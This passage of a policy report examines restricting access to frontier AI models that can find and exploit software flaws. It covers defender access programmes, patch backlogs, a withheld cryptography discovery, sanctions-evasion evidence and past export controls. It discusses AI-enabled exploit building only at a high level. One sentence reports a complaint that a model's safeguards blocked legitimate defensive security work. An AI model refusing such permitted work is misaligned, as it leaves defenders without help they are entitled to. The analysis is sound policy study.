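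The waiting times are also independent, whereas one open-weight release can end the wait for adversaries and defenders on the same day. If the waits were correlated but their averages stayed the same, the formulas for access would still hold. But there would be less time when adversaries have a substitute and defenders do not, which is the most harmful situation. Because large gaps do disproportionate harm in the full model, assuming independence probably makes controlled access look somewhat worse than it should.

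In Commey's model, each group chooses how hard to look for a substitute, but that choice doesn't depend on how strict the restriction is or what the other group does. But a state that learns of a powerful AI model it can't buy might spend more on stealing it, and attackers who know that defenders have early access might hurry to use the flaws they have already found.

Commey's values are invented, and the baseline wait of just over a year for sophisticated adversaries looks too long for building exploits, given how soon GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview. But defenders could download GLM-5.3 too, so changing only the adversaries' rate would be misleading. Commey keeps the published evidence on real models separate from the calculations because a lag between release dates doesn't measure how long any particular group needs.

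Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a real decision would require. They include how long each side would need to get an adequate substitute, how much harm would come from attackers who could act only with an easy public release, and how long defenders need to turn access into working protection. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with the tools already available, so developers often don't collect even the simplest relevant evidence.

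## Do defenders use the time that withholding buys?

Withholding a model postpones attacks, but it prevents them only if somebody uses the delay to fix the flaws attackers would have exploited. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders early access to models that are good at finding software flaws. Large companies used this access to repair a lot of their own code. By November, maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A near match for Anthropic's Mythos Preview had by then been publicly downloadable for about two months.

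### The adaptation buffer

In 2025, Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can't keep a dangerous capability away from attackers indefinitely. The best model costs more to train each year, but once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. To stop novices from getting help with an attack on the power grid, a government would therefore have to watch more and smaller developers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion.

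Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep such models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner shares their view of the danger and accepts that these measures may have a place, but mainly as a way to gain time. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use that time to train the operators of water and power systems, plan for recovery from a major attack, or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. The buffer gets longer if companies delay open releases or if better forecasts let defenders start preparing sooner.

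*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing the capability or how far it spreads. Society can make harmful use harder or more costly, stop it from succeeding (for example, by patching software), or limit the damage afterwards. Spare capacity and rapid repair plans limit the damage, and a hospital can arrange them without access to any frontier model.

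Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to doing the latter with GLM-5.3. Toner also excludes loss of control from the argument, because people have long experience with criminals using dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

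### What the chosen defenders did

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, stated that about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 400 of these in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. These results are good evidence that a company with its own engineers can use a head start, though Anthropic did not give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

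OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber admits individuals as well as organisations. In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of verified people and hundreds of teams, and added a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) reports that by August the company was putting its models into security companies' products. This could help customers who would never apply for access themselves.

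OpenAI's clearest figures for repairs come from Codex Security, a code-scanning tool. DIGIT reported that people had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed. A finding can be trivial, so this total can't be compared with Anthropic's.

### Finding flaws has outpaced fixing them

Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, which companies everywhere build into their products. Outside security firms check many of the candidate flaws before Anthropic reports them, but it sends others to maintainers unchecked. The table compares figures from May with the latest that Anthropic (2026) has published. The May figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as recorded by Openwall (2026), a host of security mailing lists, except the figure for candidates, which comes from the progress report.

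| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. The true position is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release unannounced, and some reports are false alarms.

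Many flaws haven't reached a maintainer. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the findings the firms reviewed. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched by then, 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported, so it leaves out repairs that were taking longer. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies using Opus 4.7 to repair their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

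A patch also protects users only once they install it. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch appears before they publish details of the flaw. Anthropic measures time only until the maintainer releases the fix, so its figures don't show how long fixes took to reach users. That delay matters more now that GLM-5.3 can build a working attack from a published Firefox fix, because a patch that few people install may help attackers more than users.

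Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The unpatched backlog is therefore probably less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company has since found that many of its reported findings were duplicates and removed them from the November totals.

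Garrity's check came at about the time Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights, so it shows roughly how far open-source repair had got when the buffer for building exploits ran out. Anthropic had 26,153 candidate flaws, had reported fewer than a tenth of them to maintainers, and counted 421 patches. Most of the repair work that Mythos Preview had made possible was still undone, though attackers still have to find the remaining flaws themselves, and many aren't worth exploiting.

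The bottleneck also limits how much a longer delay would have helped. At the pace of that summer and autumn, another month would have produced about 100 more patches across all 680 projects. Slow defenders also gain little from a longer window in Commey's formula for acting in time. Giving maintainers money and engineers would probably help more. OpenAI has started a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits, Patch the Planet, to help more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, turn findings into fixes. According to the security researcher Katie Moussouris, the White House launched a clearinghouse in July to validate findings and decide which repairs come first.

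### Who went without

Glasswing began with large technology firms, and critics object that hospitals, small maintainers and allied countries needed help more. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, listed hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk. Many signatories sell AI or security products, but the access programmes had mostly not reached the organisations they were warning about.

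Anthropic replies that a repair in widely used code protects everyone who relies on it. A hospital can do without Mythos Preview if its suppliers fix their software, but it needs staff who can install the updates without disrupting care. A small maintainer with a queue of unread reports has little use for a model that is better at finding flaws, though one that writes and tests good patches could help. The complaint about allies is harder to answer because, although Glasswing spread to other countries, the June order showed that Washington could cut off their access overnight. When Lutnick first restored Mythos 5, his list consisted of American companies and agencies.

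That order also took tools from American defenders. SC Media reported that two days later a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to lift the order. More than 100 security specialists signed. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they, like Anthropic, argued that other public models could produce what the Amazon researchers had got from Fable 5. Moussouris, who signed, called for defenders to get their access back, including within Glasswing.

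The letter's argument is partly self-defeating, because if other models can do the same work, defenders could switch to them as easily as attackers. Defenders might not, because they have to follow policies that don't bind attackers, as Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media. A criminal can switch in an afternoon, but a bank may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model or need weeks to approve any new supplier.

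Losing Mythos 5 was more serious because, according to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn a demonstrated flaw into a fully autonomous attack. Defenders use such attacks to see which flaws matter most. The cut-off still probably did only modest damage, because approved organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks and maintainers already had well over a thousand unpatched reports to work through. A cut-off of several months would have harmed defenders much more, and permanent filters might too. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained that its safeguards were still blocking legitimate defensive work.

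Some defenders do well with weaker models, since Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in exploiting flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier denies that it finds flaws any better than other models do, and he is suspicious that so few of the flaws have patches. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

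If Schneier is right, exclusive access gave defenders little they couldn't already have had. But withholding the strongest model from everyone else then does little harm to ordinary defenders, since they can do most of their repairs without it. His objection is a stronger argument against Anthropic's publicity than against a delay.

### The weaknesses in deployed cryptography

In December 2026, developers tested a different kind of buffer by withholding details of a discovery as well as the models that made it. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had told them of discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased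 models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

Unlike most of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog, these weaknesses already have a remedy. Post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand future quantum computers, rests on different mathematics and doesn't share them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says this cryptography already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Much of the adaptation therefore happened before the discovery, because governments had planned for quantum attacks on the same systems. This supports Toner's point that a good forecast can lengthen a buffer as well as secrecy can.

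Anthropic and OpenAI are using the time. They now plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Britain has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, although its officials confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

How long the secret will last is uncertain. Two laboratories reached such results separately, so a third might too, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI have similar resources and some of the strongest models in the world, so their success is little evidence of how soon a weaker developer could repeat it. They haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, and they are keeping the exact dates secret, so outsiders can't work out how far apart the discoveries were. If foreign developers trail in this work by the four to seven months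 that British testers measured for hacking, they could find the weaknesses by about mid-2027. The two companies would be finishing their switch around then, and Britain's deadline would still be more than three years away.

Secrecy also makes the repair harder to organise. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders began guessing within two days at what was being kept secret. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda looked at which algorithms the NSA wanted removed and inferred an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Neither claim has official confirmation. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and take down important systems.

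Officials can't easily avoid showing attackers where to look, because they have to tell defenders what to replace. But an attacker who has guessed the algorithm still has to discover the method, which the companies are withholding, so the secrecy may keep most of its value even if Valsorda is right.

### How to measure whether a buffer was used

The most useful measure of whether defenders used the time gained by withholding a model would be the share of exposed machines running the fix on the day a particular group of attackers obtains an adequate substitute. Counts of flaws found or patched cannot settle the question. Makers of software that updates itself can often see which versions their customers run, so some of the data probably exist already.

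Testers could also measure the change directly. They could give GLM-5.3 the versions of important programs that people were running in April 2026 and the versions they were running when the model's weights were released, then count the serious flaws it can exploit in each set. A much lower count for the later versions would mean that defenders had used the time, regardless of what the dashboards recorded.

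Researchers would need a further comparison to credit the fall to withholding, because defenders with public models would have fixed some flaws anyway. Anthropic admitted organisations to Glasswing in stages, so researchers could compare repairs at organisations that joined early with repairs at similar ones that joined later. Anthropic probably chose the most capable organisations first, which would make the benefit look larger than it was unless researchers allowed for it.

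The share of internet traffic with post-quantum protection is, on its own, a poor measure of how far defenders have upgraded their cryptography. A few large websites and browsers account for much of that traffic, so the share can rise even if banks' internal networks and power station controls have not been upgraded. Officials would need a count of those systems and the date each one changed over, and Anthropic and OpenAI would eventually have to publish when they made their discoveries.

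## What does research on economic sanctions show about substitute suppliers?

Economists have used customs records, which cover most goods that cross a border, to measure what happens when some countries stop selling to a target and others continue. No similar records show who runs a downloaded AI model. Russia is the best-documented case. After Western governments banned many exports to it in 2022, Russia replaced about half of the lost imports through other countries, often late and at higher prices. It seems to have been most successful at replacing some of the goods it most wanted for the war.

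### How researchers detect rerouting

In third-country rerouting, a trader ships a banned good to its target through a country that has not joined the ban. Because the trader has reason to hide this, researchers compare two countries' records of the same trade, known as mirror statistics. If Austria reports selling €10 million of engine parts to Armenia, and Armenia reports buying €2 million, most of the parts probably went somewhere else. Small gaps are normal, because importers' figures include freight and insurance and goods take time to arrive. A gap that opens suddenly when sanctions begin is much stronger evidence of rerouting.

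In *The Undoing of Economic Sanctions*, Fisman, Marcolongo and Wu applied this method to Ukraine's March 2017 ban on trade with Donbas, the breakaway eastern region that held almost all of the country's anthracite coal. After the ban, the coal could leave Donbas only through Russia. Russia's reported imports of Ukrainian anthracite tripled, while Ukraine reported no exports to Russia. Ukraine's power plants still needed anthracite, so Ukraine began importing it from Russia, and was probably buying back coal from Donbas.

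The Western sanctions on Russia cover thousands of products, so detecting evasion takes more work. In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) used monthly trade data from 2017 to 2023. They simultaneously compared EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic with exports to the rest of the world, the months before sanctions with those after, and sanctioned products with unsanctioned ones. An economic boom in Kazakhstan would raise imports of both kinds of product, so it would not look like evasion. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose about 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. The new routes took two to four months to set up.

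Many of these goods never reached the country named on the paperwork. Before the war, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic recorded receiving between 89% and 110% of one type of vehicle part that the EU and Britain reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded 30%. The rest presumably stayed in Russia, which the lorries had to cross. About half of the unusual trade with the three countries disappeared in this way.

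Chupilkin and colleagues then calculated a substitution ratio for each product, dividing the unusual rise in exports to the three neighbours by the fall in direct exports to Russia. For cars with large engines, exports to the neighbours rose by $274 million and direct exports fell by $606 million, a ratio of 45%. The ratio was above 50% for more than 450 product categories and above 100% for portable computers. For all sanctioned goods together, it was under 10%, so a study of computers alone would greatly overstate how much of the lost trade this route replaced.

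The method can't prove that a particular computer reached Russia, and it misses goods that smugglers never declare. Earlier studies of other sanctions often found no rerouting. One that Chupilkin and colleagues cite, on small-arms embargoes, found nothing abnormal in the neighbours' trade, but arms smugglers are unlikely to declare their shipments honestly to customs.

### What Russia lost and what it replaced

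Russia's larger trading partners, especially China and Turkey, replaced far more of the lost imports than its small neighbours did. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) measured all the routes together, using Russian customs records that list where each shipment came from and where its goods originated. They matched these records to bans by 35 countries, which covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value.

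Up to the end of 2023, Russia's imports that a ban directly covered fell by 55% compared with other imports. Imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose by 138%, from a smaller base. Total imports of sanctioned products still fell by 27%, so Egorov and colleagues conclude that the other routes offset about half of the loss, which this report calls a leakage of about one half.

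Russian firms mostly kept buying the products they already knew, through middlemen in friendly countries, rather than switching to substitutes. Almost all of the increase in trade through those countries consisted of goods that originated elsewhere, and about two-thirds of it came originally from the countries that had imposed the bans.

The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, tracks 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to Russia's weapons. Its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half. China now supplies about 75% of them, up from 25–30% before the war. China has been a real substitute for Western suppliers of computer-controlled machine tools, and Russia now imports more of these tools than it did before the invasion.

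An earlier edition by Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) reports, however, that China did not replace the Western supply of integrated circuits for precision weapons, the most advanced category. Hong Kong became the largest source, but its sales hardly made up for what Dutch suppliers alone had sold. Some of the goods from Hong Kong were probably Western chips resold at a mark-up.

Egorov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the value of Russia's semiconductor imports eventually rose to about twice its 2021 level. They count a broader range of chips and use Russia's own records, while the KSE tracker relies on what Russia's trading partners report. The KSE researchers say that their method systematically undercounts evasion. Their institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) had put imports of priority battlefield goods in early and mid-2023 only 10% below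 their pre-sanctions level. Some of the larger fall in the tracker may therefore reflect unreported trade.

The chip ban may have reduced Russia's chip purchases even if they doubled. Russia's arms factories wanted far more chips once the war began, and without sanctions they might have bought three or four times as many as before. Egorov and colleagues therefore warn against judging the ban by the raw totals.

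**The case that sanctions on Russia failed** rests on the Western components that Ukrainian authorities still regularly find in Russian weapons. A June 2025 draft by Egorov and colleagues found that sanctions had not reduced imports of the critical components used in weapons, although the later version shows the total value of those imports somewhat below the 2021 level.

**The case that sanctions worked** rests on the delay and lost revenue that came with evading them. Replacement supplies took a month or two to start arriving. Russian firms that had imported the banned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue compared with other firms, and those in science and technology lost about 18%. The value of the government contracts they won fell by 31%. Their competitors did not make up the lost output. Firms would not have suffered these losses if other suppliers had been just as good.

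Both cases are strong because they largely concern different buyers. The average importer lost a lot, while buyers of the most wanted military goods seem to have lost less, perhaps because the Russian state and its suppliers put most of their effort into the goods the army needed. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, though, since firms that had worked on military contracts also lost revenue.

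### What higher prices reveal

A mark-up is one sign of partial success. If Russia spends half as much on a component and pays 50% more for each one, it gets only a third as many as before. The studies measure mark-ups in several ways, and get very different results:

| Goods | Price difference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EU goods sold directly to Russia, compared with the expected price | 11% higher | Chupilkin and colleagues |
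| Goods sold to Russia by Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic | about 70% higher | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Battlefield goods from China in 2025, compared with what China's other customers pay | about 300% higher | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| Battlefield goods from all suppliers, compared with world prices | under 50% higher for most of the war | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| All sanctioned products, by weight, compared with unsanctioned ones | no clear rise | Egorov and colleagues |

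A premium of 300% means that Russia pays China four times as much as other buyers do. Sanctions may not explain all of it, since Russia already paid China more than others did in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better versions or smaller amounts. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no causal claim and warn that the results depend heavily on the method. But the premium doubled in 2023, when Russia came to depend on Chinese supply, which suggests that Chinese sellers used their stronger position to charge more.

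The last row may hide a loss of quality. If a factory replaces a German bearing with a cheaper one that wears out sooner, the price per kilogram falls even though the factory is worse off. Egorov and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for their result.

### Who evades, and why

Middlemen often take much of the profit from evasion. According to a summary of the research for the Cato Institute, the Donbas blockade left the region's coal mines able to sell only to Russian traders. The traders resold the coal to Ukraine at roughly the world price but paid the mines well below it, so the mines earned much less.

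Iranian exporters had a similar experience when they needed substitute buyers. Haidar (2017), in *Sanctions and export deflection*, studied Iran's non-oil exporters between 2006 and 2011. After countries imposed sanctions in 2008, two-thirds of these exports went to countries that had not joined the sanctions, and total exports rose. But the firms had to cut their prices to enter the new markets and ended up worse off.

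In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early identifies two motives for helping a sanctioned country. Some countries help because their traders can make money. They are often allies of the country imposing the sanctions and expect the alliance to protect them from punishment. The United Arab Emirates, an American partner, became a hub for trade with Iran this way. Other governments give aid for political reasons, even at a loss, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba.

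Trade for profit should be easier to stop, because traders will give up once the likely penalty exceeds their profit. India's sales to Russia of one group of electronics with military uses rose from at most $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues link the drop to a letter in which a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks about such business in July. The timing fits that explanation, though sales may have fallen for other reasons.

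Banks seem to be a useful point of pressure more generally. Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting of products that traders usually buy with a bank's letter of credit, since the banks at both ends have to check the customer. But small economies can lose a lot by cooperating with sanctions. In 2022 the extra Western trade equaled 8–11% of economic output in Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic.

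### Do joint sanctions work better?

A country that restricts exports alone may lose customers to its allies. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) examines American controls on sales to China of products used in the semiconductor industry. After the United States acted alone, exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose.

When more countries join in sanctions, the target has fewer substitute suppliers. In *Trade sanctions*, Crozet, Hinz and Šváb (2026) use an economic model to estimate that the 2022 sanctions cost Russia about 2.6% of its real income, while the EU and Britain lost about 0.1% on average. They find that adding members to a coalition increases the pressure at little extra cost to most of them, though some small economies close to Russia lose more.

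Several older studies found that joint sanctions succeeded less often than unilateral ones. Daniel Drezner argued in 2000 that the cause was poor enforcement, because countries that join a coalition gradually resume trading with the target unless an international organisation helps hold them to their promise. Governments may also save coalitions for the hardest disputes, which would make joint sanctions look less effective than they are. In 2009, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan studied a newer and larger set of cases and found that joint sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones.

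In this debate, success means that the target gave in to a political demand. The best-known estimate, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is that sanctions at least partly succeed about a third of the time. In 1997 Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among their 115 cases and accepted only five, or about 4% of the total. He concluded that military force had settled 18 of the others.

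Both figures leave out successful threats, because a target that gives in early never faces sanctions. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries, 60 give in at once, and 10 of the remaining 40 give in after sanctions begin. The sanctions have a success rate of 25%, but threats and sanctions together worked in 70% of cases. A count of formal orders to AI companies would have the same gap. It would include the order to Anthropic but miss OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

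These success rates are of little use for judging whether withholding a model reduces danger, because sanctions can fail to change a government's mind and still deprive its army of parts. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026), for instance, finds that sanctions raised the cost of the war for Russia but cannot replace military and financial support for Ukraine. Studies of what reached the target are a better guide for AI.

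### Which findings carry over to AI models?

A missile destroys the chips inside it, so Russia has to get around the ban again for every batch. Each purchase gives officials another chance to stop a shipment or deter a bank from handling the payment. A group that downloads an open-weight model needs to succeed only once, because it can then copy the model for free and use it for years. The finding that Russia got less of what it wanted therefore doesn't apply to downloaded models. It does apply to closed models, whose users depend on the developer for every request, and to the chips that run downloaded models, which smugglers have to move physically.

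Russia pays higher prices under sanctions because few sellers will deal with it and each shipment carries a risk. But anyone can copy a published AI model at almost no cost, so no seller can charge a mark-up for the model itself. Even resold access to closed models is often cheaper than the official service. A low price therefore doesn't prove that a restriction on AI has failed. The quality of Russia's imports may also have fallen, and this is a better guide to the effect of AI restrictions. Researchers should test what blocked users can do with the model they end up with.

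Traders needed up to four months to set up new routes into Russia, but the delay in replacing an AI model could be much shorter or much longer. A capable user can switch almost immediately if a good enough open-weight model already exists. Otherwise, everyone has to wait until a developer trains one or somebody steals the original model.

Russian firms mostly obtained the original Western goods rather than substitutes, because companies in other countries could still buy them and ship them to Russia. A ban on AI users in particular countries has the same weakness, since customers elsewhere can resell access. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone, resellers had no access left to sell. A complete withdrawal can therefore stop rerouting, which Western governments could not do with chips and machine tools. But it also leaves every user looking for a substitute, and developers can switch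 models far more easily than factories can replace machines.

Averages hid large differences between products in the Russian case. They do the same for AI models, because the capability gap between frontier models and foreign substitutes also varies widely from task to task. Differences between buyers probably matter for AI too. If buyers of military goods evaded sanctions better than the average importer, leakage measured among ordinary AI users may understate leakage for a hostile state.

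Researchers can't use mirror statistics to detect the use of open-weight models, because downloads don't appear in customs records. Developers of closed models can look for resellers in their account records, but those records don't cover people who have switched to a model on their own machines. Banks and cloud companies could check customers who rent a model, much as banks check traders, but they have no similar role once someone runs the model privately.

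**Joint action.** A coalition matters even more for open-weight models than for goods, because a single developer that publishes a model can supply the whole world, while Armenia could reroute only what its traders could finance and move. Leaving one minor supplier of machine tools out of a trade ban does limited damage, but leaving one developer with an adequate open-weight model out of an AI ban can defeat it for every task that model does well. But an AI coalition needs fewer members, because far fewer countries can train such a model than can re-export goods.

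Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026) found in *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force* that trade often recovers quickly once governments lift sanctions, especially short ones. Paying customers may return to a closed model just as readily after a brief cut-off. But anyone who downloaded a foreign model during the cut-off will still have it.

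## What happened when other technologies were controlled while foreign suppliers existed?

Controls on a single technology are a closer parallel to withholding an AI model than the sanctions on Russia, which covered thousands of products at once. Some of these controls have lasted for decades. Nuclear suppliers that agreed on what not to sell seem to have delayed several weapons programmes by years. American limits on encryption software, commercial satellites and armed drones mostly sent buyers to other suppliers. It is easier to find out how much these controls cost exporters in lost orders than whether they made anyone safer, because nobody can count any attacks they prevented.

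### The foreign-availability test

In 1949 the United States and its allies began using the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict exports of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc. According to International Business-Government Counsellors, a consulting firm, the US government already recognised that American controls alone would not work if the Soviet Union could buy the same goods elsewhere.

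In 1987, a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, studied CoCom's export controls. According to the panel's *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, CoCom aimed to deny the Soviet Union advanced technology, or at least delay its access. For the controls to succeed, the panel concluded, the main CoCom members had to police their own exports, including goods resold through other countries, and newly industrialised countries outside CoCom had to adopt similar rules for the goods they made themselves. Even then, export controls could not stop espionage, which accounted for a high proportion of the most significant Soviet gains.

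Congress had meanwhile tried to remove controls that achieved nothing. From 1977 it told the president not to restrict goods that buyers could freely get from other countries, unless national security required it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the version in force in May 2026, requires four findings:

- The foreign product is of comparable quality in its function, its performance and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.
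- The target country can actually get the product, by making it or by buying it from a third country.
- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
- There is enough of the product to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China, this means enough to meet its military needs.

An exporter usually starts the process by submitting evidence, such as sales receipts, brochures or an eyewitness report of the foreign product in use. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, adds intelligence and technical analysis from other agencies. The Commerce Secretary then has four months to decide. If the product meets the test for foreign availability, the national-security control ends unless the president overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, or at most eighteen, while American diplomats try to persuade the other supplier's government to cut off the supply.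 If they fail, BIS has to lift the control. A control that also rests on foreign-policy grounds can continue.

The test has rarely led to a control being removed. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that Commerce had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and finished nine. Two of the nine ended a control, one on saws for cutting silicon wafers and the other on a type of infrared detector, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988). In three more, Commerce decided that the exporter had never needed a licence. The nine took 16 months on average, although the law envisaged 90 days. The Defense Department often disputed findings that a foreign substitute existed but had never disputed a finding that none did. The National Academies' panel, which evidently counted differently, reported that 3 of 20 assessments had found a foreign substitute. It concluded that Defense had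 acquired a veto the law did not give it.

By 1991 a second panel had judged the process "largely ineffective". The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) says CoCom greatly relaxed its rules in June 1990 because the White House put pressure on the agencies, bypassing the usual procedure.

The test then went unused for more than 20 years, according to Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* (2015). In 2014 SEMI, a trade association for makers of chipmaking equipment, claimed that Chinese companies sold plasma etching tools as good as the American ones that needed an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) opened an assessment of tools that could make features of 65 nanometres or less. Officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a factory that used a Chinese tool. Commerce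 announced in the Federal Register (2015) that China could get enough comparable tools without American suppliers. A Federal Register rule in May 2015 made the American tools eligible for a licence exception.

The few positive findings do not show that foreign substitutes were rare. GAO (1987) later reported that Commerce had acknowledged that almost everything it controlled on foreign-policy grounds was widely available abroad. The regulation also seems neglected, since its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been NATO allies since 2004.

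If officials applied the test to AI, a Chinese open-weight model would easily meet three of the four criteria, because anyone can download it. The dispute would be over the fourth, comparable quality. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 might have passed as a substitute for Mythos 5 in ordinary programming but would have failed in building exploits. Four months is also a long time for a decision. A finding that Mythos Preview had no substitute could have gone out of date within weeks, when GLM-5.3 appeared. And because the criteria for a rival country concern its military needs, officials could find that a substitute exists even if some criminals can't run it.

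### Encryption: many suppliers and a free copy

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The Commerce Department said terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their communications. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce's list in 1996, he exempted it from the foreign-availability test, so exporters could not challenge the control by pointing to a competitor's product. His order stated that exports could do harm even if comparable foreign products existed or appeared to exist, and that officials could not discuss the facts without revealing secrets. The secrecy made some sense, because an intelligence agency that knows a foreign product is weak has good reason not to reveal it.

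*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries eighteen months earlier. One of the groups behind the survey had bought or downloaded many of them over the years and judged their average quality comparable to that of American products. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research. The researchers could confirm strong algorithms in only 167 of the products, so the total overstates the choice, but a user needs only one good program.

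An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found less cause for alarm. It found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels suggested. Customers couldn't tell that these products were less secure, so they sometimes chose them over American ones.

The best evidence of lost business concerns Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers. Within four years it had half of Europe's internet banking market, according to a committee that advised the US government. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had cost American companies sales of other software too. This doesn't show whether terrorists became harder to monitor. The banks'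 customers were presumably safer with Brokat's product, so leakage reduced harm in this case.

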